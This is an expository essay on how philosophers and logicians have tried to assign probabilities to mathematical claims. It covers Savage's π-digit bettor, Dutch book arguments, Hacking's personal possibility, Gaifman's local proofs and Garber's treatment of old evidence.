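# Logical uncertainty before logical induction: how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, 1967–2016

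## Why the laws of probability demand certainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. A person who knows all the rules of arithmetic may still not know whether some 200-digit number is prime, or what the billionth decimal digit of π is. Observing the world would not help, because the answer follows from the rules and the person lacks only the calculation. Probability theory, the standard mathematical account of how confident a reasonable person should be, rules out this kind of doubt in its usual form, because it requires complete certainty about every statement that has a proof. Since the 1960s, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to relax that requirement while keeping the rest of the theory.

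The American statistician Leonard J. Savage, who had done much to establish the theory of personal probability in the 1950s, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory in full, this person must first compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Most people would instead give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth, which the theory forbids.

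### Probability laws for sentences

The theory starts from degrees of belief. An agent's degree of belief in a sentence A, written P(A), is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the agent is that A is true. One common way to give the number a meaning is through prices: as the philosopher Alan Hájek explains it, a degree of belief of ½ in heads corresponds to valuing a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. Two laws then govern the numbers:

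- If A is provable, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B are incompatible, so that "not both A and B" is provable, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

"A or not-A" is provable, so its probability is 1. Its two halves are incompatible, so their probabilities add, which gives P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. If a proof refutes A, then not-A has probability 1 and A has probability 0. Now suppose that A entails B, meaning that B can be derived from A (written A ⊢ B). Then A and not-B are incompatible, so P(A) + P(not-B) is the probability of "A or not-B", which cannot exceed 1. Since P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B), so a consequence must be at least as probable as the sentence it follows from. Two sentences that entail each other must therefore have the same probability.

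Let D be the sentence "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 9". The series π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) determines every digit, so a long but finite calculation will either prove or refute D. P(D) must be 1 if the calculation proves D and 0 if it refutes D, so a probability of 1/10 is wrong either way. An agent violates the laws of probability until it assigns the correct value, even though the laws don't provide a way to find out which value is correct.

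David Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, spelled out how much this requires. If Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be carried out in standard set theory, the theorem follows from that theory's axioms. By the entailment law, anyone at any time who trusted those axioms to degree 0.5 should have trusted the theorem at least that much, and likewise every other theorem that follows from them. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, meaning certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of one's beliefs.

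Omniscience also leaves an agent with nothing to learn from a proof. The standard rule for learning is conditionalization: on learning E, replace P(A) with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). If E is a theorem, P(E) is already 1 and P(A and E) is just P(A), so the division returns the number the agent started with, for every A whatsoever. (The same arithmetic causes trouble in science, where a fact that everyone already knows cannot raise the probability of a new theory; philosophers call that the problem of old evidence.)

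Working mathematicians are often uncertain about mathematical claims, as some writers on probability had noticed. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya treated confidence in a conjecture as a matter of degree. It rises as the conjecture's consequences are verified, though Pólya would specify only the direction of the change, not its size. The British statistician I. J. Good also allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. The philosopher Mary Hesse, whom Corfield quotes, doubted that probability could account for belief in Goldbach's conjecture, because mathematical theorems are matters of proof. Corfield answers that proofs are fallible and that much besides proof affects mathematicians' confidence, which seems right.

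### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, appeals to betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which an agent believes S to degree 0.51 and also believes not-S to degree 0.51. The agent therefore values a $1 bet on either at 51 cents and buys both for $1.02. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens. The loss arises because the agent's degrees of belief break the addition law.

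A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for someone who doubts a theorem. Suppose an agent believes a theorem T to degree 0.9. The agent will then sell a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if T is true. T is true in every possible world, so the ticket always pays out and the agent loses 10 cents.

A bookmaker can also make a sure profit from Savage's bettor, but here the argument starts to look odd. With one tenth on each digit, the ten tickets together cost exactly $1 and return exactly $1, so a bookmaker who trades the whole set gains nothing. To make a sure profit, the bookmaker must buy only the ticket on the correct digit, which requires knowing the digit. Corfield objects that losing to a better-informed opponent does not prove that a bettor is irrational, since it also happens to people who bet on physics or on the date of the next general election.

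A defender of the argument can reply that someone who loses a bet on an election date would have won in some other possible world, while someone who bets on the wrong digit of π would have lost in all of them. The argument therefore depends on which worlds the words "whatever happens" cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main article on Dutch book arguments notes that some versions of the probability axioms require certainty only for the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), some for all logical truths, and some for all necessary truths. Under the narrowest version, an agent may doubt a digit of π, since no truth table reveals it. De Finetti accepted such doubt. In a passage from 1974 that Corfield reproduces, he wrote that even among tautologies "we always find ourselves in a state of uncertainty", and gave the billionth decimal place of π as an example.

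### Mersenne's impossible belief

A probability is usually interpreted as the weight given to a set of possible worlds. In *Probabilities over Rich Languages*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) match each sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true, and the sentence's probability is that set's total weight. Being 70% sure of rain means putting 70% of the weight on rainy worlds. If it stays dry, the belief was wrong, but it still described something that could have happened.

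Mathematical error does not fit the picture of belief as weight spread over possible worlds. In the seventeenth century the French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. MacTutor's biography *Frank Nelson Cole* writes the number out as 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. That product is the same in every possible world, so Mersenne's claim is true in none of them, and every way of spreading weight over worlds gives it probability 0. Yet nobody would call his belief mad, and it had a definite content, different from that of "2 + 2 = 5", which also gets probability 0.

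The later history shows that the sure loss in the Dutch book argument hardly depends on what a bettor could see. Nobody could have known that Mersenne would lose his bet on 2^67 − 1 until 1876, when Édouard Lucas showed that the number is composite without finding its factors, according to the PrimePages entry *193707721*. For the next 27 years, mathematicians could be certain that the number had factors and still have no idea whether 193,707,721 was one of them, although the laws of probability required certainty about both. Then, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole silently worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board, multiplied its two prime factors and sat down. Cole later said that finding them had taken "three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), though checking the product by hand takes only a few minutes.

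### Three ways of not knowing

Savage's complaint was about the effort of calculation. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher, replied in the same journal issue with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) and distinguished this problem from two worse ones.

An agent that wants a remote digit of π has a method that is certain to work but would rather not do the computation. Ordinary decision theory recommends gathering information when its expected benefit outweighs the effort, but the standard theory applies that rule only to observation, not to calculation. Corfield, building on a point of Hacking's, notes that logical omniscience requires an agent to do unlimited mathematics before betting, yet does not require even a glance down at the colour of its own socks. The agent needs to look only when doing so serves the aim of maximizing expected utility, and Corfield sees no reason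 why the same aim should not decide how much to calculate.

For other questions, nobody has a method that is sure to find the answer. Before Wiles, a mathematician with an unlimited budget could have tested Fermat's Last Theorem case by case, but if the theorem was true, the testing would never have finished. Advice to work out the answer first would not have helped.

Finally, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can sort the sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") into the provable and the unprovable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any given theorem, but if a sentence has no proof, the search may run forever, and no general rule determines when to stop. An agent therefore cannot follow any rule that assigns probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, however much time or money it has.

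### Full coherence as a distribution over complete theories

A theory is a set of axioms and everything they prove. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls P coherent with respect to a theory if P assigns 1 to every theorem and if, whenever the theory proves two sentences incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. These are the two laws from above, with "provable" now meaning provable from a particular set of axioms.

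If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it leaves some sentences undecided, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. One can extend it by adding an undecided sentence or its negation, then repeating this without end for the sentences that remain undecided. The result is a complete consistent extension, which is a consistent set of sentences that contains all the theorems and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. There are infinitely many such extensions. Haim Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, showed that every coherent P distributes weight over them, with P(A) equal to the total weight of the extensions that contain A.

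Suppose we list all sentences in a fixed order and build a tree that forks at each one, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. A coherent P gives each branch a weight equal to the probability that all the choices along it hold. By the addition law, the weights on the two sides of a fork add up to the weight of the branch they grow from. A branch whose choices contradict each other or the axioms has weight zero. All the weight therefore lies on paths that never reach a contradiction, and each such path is a complete consistent extension of the axioms.

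A coherent agent can therefore be uncertain only about questions the axioms leave open. It may assign probability 0.9 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. But all the extensions of the axioms agree on the digits of π and on the output of any computation that finishes, so the agent must assign probability 0 or 1 to claims about them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

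### Why no program can compute such a distribution

No program can calculate these ideal degrees of belief, however slowly. This does not follow simply from the fact that no program can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. A program computes a real number if it can approximate it to any requested accuracy, and an answer of "1, to within a millionth" does not distinguish a theorem from a sentence with probability 0.9999999. A program that computed P would therefore not necessarily be able to recognise theorems.

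To prove the missing step, we suppose that a program could compute a coherent P to any desired accuracy. We then go down the tree, taking the sentences in order and keeping either the sentence or its negation each time.

1. Let B stand for everything kept so far, and suppose P(B) is positive. At the start nothing has been kept, B is a trivial truth and P(B) = 1.
2. Take the next sentence A. The conditional probabilities P(A given B) and P(not-A given B) add up to 1, so they cannot both be small.
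3. Compute P(A given B) with an error of less than ¼. If the estimate is ½ or more, keep A, whose true conditional probability must be above ¼. If the estimate is below ½, then P(A given B) is below ¾, so keep not-A, which again has more than ¼.
4. The new B has more than a quarter of the old one's probability. After n steps P(B) is at least (¼)^n, so it never reaches zero, and the division in step 3 always works.

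The kept sentences form a complete theory, because every sentence or its negation is among them. They are consistent, because a contradiction would need only finitely many of them, and any finite collection of them has positive probability, while a contradictory collection has probability 0. They include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and so never survives step 3. The program would therefore compute a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, rules that out, because a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic leaves some sentence undecided if a program can list its axioms.

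The ¼ matters because a program that has only approximations can never confirm that a probability is exactly zero. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, avoid this problem another way, by refining the estimates until they show that one side is positive. They also show that weakening the requirement, so that the program approximates each probability only from below or only from above, doesn't help. Subtracting a lower bound on P(not-A) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(A), so a program that could approximate every sentence's probability from one side could do it from both.

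People disagree about whether this undermines the laws as standards of rationality. The forum post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* mentions the objection that betting arguments assume enough processing power, and adds that uncomputability makes the objection worse, since no amount of power could meet the demand. Josiah Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues from the principle that "ought" implies "can" that a norm no computable agent can satisfy is not a norm for real agents. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whom Lopez-Wild discusses, defends ideal standards on the grounds that they were never meant to be attainable, and that any lower standard has to draw an arbitrary line between limitations that excuse people and those that do not. Lopez-Wild replies that the ideal standard makes everyone irrational, the careful planner as well as the reader of tea leaves.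 Carr may be right that an ideal is worth having, but the only guidance this one gives Savage's bettor is to name the correct digit.

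## Requiring coherence only with what the agent knows or can derive: Hacking and Gaifman

Both laws of probability depend on what is provable. One way to make them achievable for a limited agent is to keep the arithmetic but replace provability. Hacking replaced it with what the agent knows, and Haim Gaifman later replaced it with what the agent can prove from a limited set of sentences.

### Personal possibility

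Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, attached degrees of belief to sentences and not to sets of possible worlds. An agent may therefore give Mersenne's claim and "2 + 2 = 5" different probabilities. Hacking called a sentence personally possible for an agent if the agent does not know it to be false. With personal possibility in place of logical possibility, the two laws become:

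- If the agent knows A (so that not-A is not personally possible), P(A) = 1.
- If the agent knows that A and B are not both true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Savage's bettor, who assigns probability one tenth to each possible digit, now obeys the laws of probability, because the bettor knows that exactly one digit is right but cannot rule out any of the ten.

In Hacking's revised Dutch book theorem, if the agent's beliefs obey the revised laws, no opponent who knows no more than the agent can know that they will win. The bookmaker who beats Savage's bettor knows more than the bettor, so that loss no longer counts against the bettor. The agent who believed both S and not-S to degree 0.51 can still be exploited, because anyone who knows that exactly one of the two is true can see a sure profit.

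Hacking also held that people learn logical facts in the same way as empirical ones. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, credits him with pressing the underlying worry, which Garber illustrates by saying that not knowing the least prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. On Hacking's account, several answers to each question are personally possible until the agent calculates or counts. Hacking also noticed that the laws of probability constrain beliefs only at a single moment. The ordinary Dutch book argument does not support the further assumption that people should update their beliefs by conditionalization.

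### Paying to think

An agent that is uncertain about the result of a calculation can ask how much doing the calculation is worth. In Hacking's example, a person has to say whether the first of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger than the second, smaller, or equal. The person gives these answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a correct answer wins $2, $2 or $4 respectively.

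A guess is worth 80 cents whichever answer the person picks, because 0.4 × $2 and 0.2 × $4 both equal $0.80. Someone who does the multiplication first will give the correct answer and collect its prize, so the expected prize before starting is 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.2 × $4 = $2.40. Calculating therefore adds $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps ($1.50) are worth taking, but seven ($1.75) are not.

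Statisticians already used this kind of sum to decide whether an experiment was worth running. To apply it to a calculation, Hacking only had to allow mathematical answers to be uncertain.

The example assumes that the work is sure to finish. If the person thinks it has only an even chance of finishing, and would otherwise guess, the gain shrinks to 80 cents, enough to pay for three steps. For an open conjecture, the person must also guess the chance of finishing, so the method still applies but its answer is only as reliable as that guess.

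Savage had suspected that any allowance for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. For example, working out the $1.60 took some thought, deciding whether that thought was worth its cost would take more, and so on without end. Hacking did not accept that this regress makes the theory paradoxical, and the comparison with experiments supports him. Planning an experiment also takes effort, as does deciding how carefully to plan it, yet nobody concludes that the theory of experiments contradicts itself. The regress does mean that an agent cannot justify all its thinking by prior calculation. At some point it has to start from habit, and the theory can be used only afterwards to judge whether the habit was a good one.

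### Too little structure

The revised laws permit some strange combinations of probabilities, such as P(A) = 1 and P(A implies B) = 1 with P(B) = 0.5. Suppose someone knows that 1001 is divisible by 7, and that if 1001 is divisible by 7 then it is not prime. Both sentences get probability 1. But the probability of "1001 is not prime" is fixed only if the person also knows that it follows from those two sentences, and Hacking's laws don't require this knowledge.

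Gaifman complained that these conditions impose too little structure. Garber made the same complaint about all proposals that require coherence only with the logic the agent knows, including, by his count, one that I. J. Good published in 1950. Most theorems of probability theory depend on logical relations between sentences. For example, a consequence is at least as probable as its premise. On Hacking's approach, each such theorem holds only for agents who have noticed the relevant relation, so very little is true of rational agents in general.

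Garber also objected that the approach brings knowledge, which philosophers find hard to define, into a theory that had needed only degrees of belief. This objection seems weaker, because conditionalization already assumes an agent who has learned E, and the theory has never included an account of what counts as learning. The lack of structure is the real difficulty, because a shortage of time alone doesn't explain how someone could doubt the result of a single obvious step.

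### Proofs that stay inside a fixed set

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Gaifman aims to excuse the agent from hard deductions but not easy ones. The obvious way is to cap the length of proofs. The agent would have to respect any entailment with a proof of, say, 100 lines or fewer, and could ignore the rest.

A cap on proof length does not work, because derivability within it is not transitive. Suppose B follows from A in 60 lines and C follows from B in another 60, both within the cap, but the shortest derivation of C from A takes 120 lines and exceeds it. The cap then requires the agent to respect the first two entailments but not the third. But P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C) imply P(A) ≤ P(C), so the agent must respect the third as well. If A is an axiom, C gets probability 1 despite the cap. Since short derivations can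 be chained repeatedly, an agent who respects every short proof must also respect very long ones.

Gaifman instead limits the sentences that a proof may use. He fixes a finite set of sentences S and calls a proof local if every line belongs to S. The agent's probabilities must be coherent relative to local proofs. A sentence with a local proof gets probability 1, and the other laws apply wherever the relevant relation has a local proof. This makes local provability transitive, because joining a local proof of B from A to a local proof of C from B gives a proof of C from A whose lines all belong to S.

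The restriction also makes the agent's obligations finite. The agent can find every sentence that has a local proof by starting with the axioms in S, adding each member of S that follows from the sentences collected so far by one application of a rule, and repeating. Every round either adds a sentence or ends the search, so a set of 500 sentences needs at most 500 rounds. A theorem in S may still have no local proof, if each of its proofs passes through some sentence outside S. For example, S could contain "2^67 − 1 is composite" but not Cole's multiplication, and the agent could then go on doubting the theorem unless S contained the lines of some other proof.

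Gaifman gives two versions, which differ in how they treat "and", "or" and "not". In one, the agent may combine the sentences of S with these words without limit, and must recognise every truth of propositional logic that results. This preserves the familiar algebra of probability, but it can be demanding, since the truth table for a combination of 300 basic sentences has 2^300 rows. In the other, a combination counts only if it also belongs to S. This limits the propositional reasoning required of the agent, but gives its beliefs a looser structure.

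Both versions handle the 1001 example better than Hacking did. If S contains A, "A implies B" and B, the step from the first two to B is a local proof, so an agent who is certain of the premises must be certain of B.

### A number that passes ten tests

Gaifman's main illustration is a method that computer scientists use to find large primes. To test a number n, they choose a random number b below n and do a quick calculation with the two. A prime n passes for every choice of b, while a composite n passes for at most a quarter of the choices. The chance that a composite number passes ten independent tests is therefore at most (¼)^10, or about one in a million.

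The one in a million is the chance that a composite number would pass all ten tests. To conclude that a number n which has passed them is almost certainly prime, as people naturally do, also requires a prior probability that n is prime. The standard theory allows only a prior of 0 or 1. Relative to a set S that contains "n is prime" and the test results, but no proof of whether n is prime, the agent may choose a prior between 0 and 1.

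Gaifman assumes a prior probability of at least 1/1000 that n is prime, so the odds against this are at most 999 to 1. A prime always passes, so passing ten tests multiplies those odds by at most 2^−20. Since 999 is less than 2^10, the new odds are below 2^−10, and the probability that n is prime is above 1 − 2^−10, or about 0.999.

He applies this to 2^400 − 593, a 121-digit number that Michael Rabin, who devised the random test, picked out in the 1970s as the largest prime below 2^400. The prior is cautious, since roughly one in 277 whole numbers of that size is prime. But only b is drawn at random in this example. 2^400 − 593 is one particular number, so the step from "one in 277 numbers like this" to "a probability of 1/277 for this one" is a judgement about what the agent knows.

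Gaifman defends such a judgement by comparing the number to a stone. The stone's composition was fixed long before anyone tested it, and a more demanding examination could perhaps settle it for good, but nobody objects to giving it a probability based on a few easy tests. The comparison is a good reply to the complaint that a number's primality was never a matter of chance, because the stone's composition is not a matter of chance now either. It is a weaker reply to someone who asks which possibilities the probability ranges over. The stone could have been made of something else, but 2^400 − 593 could not have been composite, so in Gaifman's theory the restriction to S has to supply the missing possibilities.

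The theory leaves open who chooses S. Restoring one missing line of a proof to S can turn a doubtful theorem into a certain one, so whether an agent counts as coherent depends on a choice that the agent, or the philosopher describing it, has already made. Gaifman realistically treats degrees of belief as shifting with context, but S grows whenever somebody thinks of a new sentence, and probabilities may then have to change without new evidence.

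Coherence relative to S also does not determine the probabilities within S. If no local proof bears on a remote digit of π, the agent may assign probability 0.1 to each value, or 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Both assignments are coherent relative to S, though almost everyone would call the second foolish.

### Later versions of Hacking's idea

Gaifman's method fixes in advance which sentences an agent can reason with. Two later philosophers returned to Hacking and tried to supply the missing structure without such a restriction. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, changes Hacking's "knows" to "can know", because otherwise a person could escape an obligation by refusing to believe something. A person can know whatever follows by a simple deductive step, but not Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof. The obligation therefore applies to someone who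 doubts that 1001 is composite.

Dogramaci is aware that it could also bring omniscience back, because every theorem of first-order logic can be reached by a long enough series of simple steps. He answers, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that people need to draw only the conclusions they are considering or ought to consider. A hiker who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, ought to consider whether she is in danger. She has no such reason to consider the thousands of intermediate lines that lead to Fermat's theorem. Someone who did consider each line in turn would be reading the proof, and it seems right that they should end up certain.

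Dogramaci adds rules for revising beliefs. If a person can know that B is true if A is, but is more confident of A than of B, they must lower their confidence in A or raise their confidence in B. The rule leaves the choice open, which is sensible because a surprising consequence may be a reason to doubt the premise.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, replaces knowledge with worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out, some of them logically impossible. In one example, an agent has beliefs about three sentences A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is "A or B". All eight ways of assigning truth and falsehood to the three are then personally possible, and any three probabilities are coherent. Once the agent notices what C means, it rules out four of the eight. P(C) must then be at least as large as each of P(A) and P(B), and no larger than P(A) + P(B). If the agent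 also learns that A and B are incompatible, it rules out one more world, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

Hacking had left open how probabilities should change during such learning. Ordinary conditionalization needs a probability for the thing learned, and Pettigrew's agent has none for "A and B are not both true". Suppose the agent has noticed what C means and gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. Only one set of weights on the four remaining worlds gives these probabilities: 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. When the agent learns that A and B are not both true, it drops the first world and scales up the other weights so that they sum to 1. A, B and C then have probabilities of 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew proves that an agent who plans to update in any other way is open to a Dutch book, with some bets placed before the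 learning and some after.

He also answers the charge that Hacking's theory excuses laziness. A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that an agent who chooses by expected value never expects free information to make the choice worse. When getting the information takes effort or other resources, the agent should get it if the expected gain outweighs them, as in the comparison of the two products. A logic teacher who doubts a simple law is therefore irrational, because checking would take almost no effort, while a first-year student who doubts the same law may not be. If thinking took no time or effort, an agent would have to know every logical truth, but not every empirical one, since observation would still take resources.

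However, the agent calculates the expected gain from its own probabilities, which limits the criticism. Suppose the person with the two products had begun with 0.98 on the first being larger and 0.01 on each of the other answers. A guess would then be worth $1.96 and a full calculation $2.02, so even one 25-cent step would not be worth paying for. Overconfident people have the least reason to check, and neither Hacking's laws nor Pettigrew's rule out overconfidence.

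Dogramaci objects that theories of this general kind may require nothing at all, because any apparent violation can count as a sign that the agent has not yet ruled out some odd world. Pettigrew replies that ruling out worlds and setting degrees of belief are separate processes, so one can go wrong without the other. For example, he has proved the law of contraposition many times and would be irrational to doubt it now. His reply shows that violations are possible, but it does not restore the structure that Garber wanted, because an agent may not have ruled out a world in which A and "A implies B" are true and B is false. Pettigrew deliberately leaves open how people come to rule worlds out.

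Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe an agent's state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each for a different kind of choice, rather than by a single set of probabilities. Someone might act on one assignment when asked to multiply 7 by 143 and on another when asked whether 1001 is prime. Each assignment must be locally coherent, and further batches of obvious logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts. Dogramaci, who discusses an earlier draft, finds their objection to Hacking sensible and expects the two approaches to fit together.

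In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead keep the full standard of coherence and measure how far people who are unsure about mathematics fall short of it. One simple measure compares the loss a bookmaker can force on a bettor with the size of the prizes. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on a theorem for 50 cents is therefore further from coherence than someone who sells it for 90 cents. This approach keeps all the theorems Garber feared losing and gives people something to improve. But it scores bettors against an answer they don't have. Savage's cautious bettor, who put 0.1 on the correct digit, does worse than a reckless one who put 0.91 on a digit for no reason and happened to be right.

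## Learning that a theory entails a known fact: Garber

Logical omniscience also distorts beliefs about the physical world. A scientist who proposes a theory rarely knows everything it entails, and discovering a new consequence can change how much confidence the theory deserves. In 1983 Garber modeled this kind of learning to answer an objection to using probability in the philosophy of science.

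### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that it shifts further than Newton's theory predicts. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, puts the excess at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5 (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity predicts an excess of 43 seconds, and he later wrote that the result had given him heart palpitations. Physicists still count this agreement among the best early evidence for the theory.

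Bayesian philosophers, who analyse science in terms of degrees of belief, usually say that evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T given E) is greater than P(T). Clark Glymour pointed out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that, by this definition, Mercury's orbit did not confirm Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers had known about the orbit's excess precession for more than half a century, so P(E) was already 1 and P(T given E) was the same as P(T), as it would be if E were a theorem. Kepler's laws likewise could not confirm Newton's theory of gravitation, because astronomers had accepted them before Newton published it.

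Garber found two problems here. One, the ahistorical problem, is to explain why E still counts as good evidence today, when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Garber thought that some counterfactual answer would work, for example that if people had not known about Mercury, learning about it would have raised their confidence in Einstein's theory. But it is often unclear what someone would have believed without E. Eells notes in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that perhaps nobody would have thought of T without E, and that the believer might be dead if knowing E had not once saved their life.

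The historical problem is to explain why Einstein's confidence in T rose in 1915 although he already knew E. The fit with Mercury's orbit should not have added to his confidence if he had designed T to produce it, but he had not. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned in 1915 that T entails E. A logically omniscient physicist could not have discovered this, because they would see every consequence of a theory as soon as they considered it. If Garber is right, the idealisation of logical omniscience, which philosophers had tolerated as harmful only in mathematics, also undermines their account of science.

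### Two ways to learn an entailment

Someone who discovers that T entails E can set P(E given T) to 1 and then adjust their other beliefs until they are coherent again. Garber calls this the evolving probability model and credits it to I. J. Good. In this model, coherence becomes a goal that a rational person may fall short of at any given moment.

The model gives little guidance about how to adjust the probabilities. Suppose that P(T) was 0.4 and P(T and E) was 0.3. After the person discovers that T entails E, the two must be equal, but the person can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4 or raise both to 0.5. The model also treats logical discoveries differently from observations, which people learn by conditionalization. Its worst fault is that it fails in Einstein's case, where E is already certain. P(E given T) is then already 1, so the model requires no change in Einstein's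 probabilities.

Garber therefore proposed that people should learn entailments the way they learn anything else. On discovering that T entails E, a person replaces P(T) with P(T given T ⊢ E), and does the same for every other sentence. The old probabilities then fully determine the new ones. But the proposal works only if P(T ⊢ E) can start below 1, and the laws of probability seem to forbid that for a true entailment.

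### A language for the problem at hand

Garber gets round this by changing what the probabilities are about. He distinguishes a global Bayesian, who wants a scientific robot with opinions about every sentence of an ideal language, from a local one, who wants something more like a pocket calculator. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand, and the calculator does not use their internal structure.

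Garber starts with a language L, which contains some basic sentences and everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". He then adds a new basic sentence "A ⊢ B" for every pair of sentences A and B in L, and again allows all combinations. He calls the larger language L*. The user knows that "T ⊢ E" means that T entails E, but in L* it is a basic sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining".

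A possible state of the world is now any assignment of truth values to the basic sentences. In some of these states "T ⊢ E" is false, even if T does entail E. Someone who bets against the entailment does not lose in every state, so the Dutch book argument does not apply to that bet. Coherence relative to L* requires certainty only about the sentences of L* that are true in every row of a truth table.

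So far, nothing connects "T ⊢ E" with T or E. Garber adds one condition to supply a connection:

P(A and B and A ⊢ B) = P(A and A ⊢ B)

The agent gives probability 0 to the case where A is true, A entails B and B is false. So an agent that is certain of A and of A ⊢ B must be certain of B (modus ponens). The agent must also give probability 0 to A if it is certain that A entails two incompatible sentences.

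Garber proves that some coherent assignment satisfies the condition and gives every sentence "A ⊢ B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology (true in every row of its truth table) and B is a contradiction, in which case the value is 0.

The proof uses a trick that limits what it shows. When A is not a tautology, Garber picks an ordinary sentence C that is incompatible with A, and gives "A ⊢ B" the same probability as C, both alone and in every combination with other sentences. A and "A ⊢ B" are then never true together, so both sides of the condition are 0. The assignment is coherent, but it describes an agent who would drop any non-tautological theory on learning that it entailed anything. It also does not allow the agent to be certain of an observed fact, so Garber needed another theorem to cover Einstein's case.

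### From 0.4 to 0.75

This further theorem applies when E is already certain. It assumes that T and E are not truth-functionally related in L in certain ways, such as T ruling out E. Then, for any values of P(T) and P(T ⊢ E) between 0 and 1, infinitely many probability assignments have those values, satisfy Garber's condition and make P(T given T ⊢ E) greater than P(T).

In Garber's numerical example, P(E) = 1, and T and T ⊢ E each have a probability of 0.4. As E is certain, only four cases have any probability:

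| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the agent discovers that T entails E, it drops the right-hand column. The left-hand column sums to 0.4, of which 0.3 belongs to the case where T is true. P(T) therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although the agent has learned nothing new about Mercury.

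To find such numbers, Garber starts from the values the four cases would have if T and T ⊢ E were independent, which are 0.16 and 0.24 in the top row and 0.24 and 0.36 in the bottom row. He then takes 0.14 from each of the two cases worth 0.24 and adds 0.14 to each of the others. The row and column totals stay the same, but T and T ⊢ E are now positively correlated. Moving 0.06 in the opposite direction would put 0.10 in the top left corner, and learning that T ⊢ E would then lower P(T) from 0.4 to 0.25.

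### When should confidence rise?

Garber proved that learning that a theory T entails a known fact can raise confidence in T, but not that it must. He noted that it does so exactly when the agent thinks the entailment is more probable if T is true than if T is false. In his example, the probability is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 if T is true and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 if T is false. Several philosophers have looked for conditions under which a reasonable person would think the entailment more probable if T is true.

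In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey considers Newton, who expected his theory to explain the tides before he knew exactly how they behaved. Jeffrey and several colleagues showed that learning that a theory entails the right answer raises a person's confidence in the theory if two conditions hold. The person had not ruled out the theory giving a wrong answer, and learning only that the theory gave some answer would not have made them more doubtful of it. Jeffrey illustrates the second condition with a theory of acupuncture that turns out to entail the correct value for the effect of gravity on the colour of light. He says people should then trust the theory less, because it probably entails everything and so contradicts itself.

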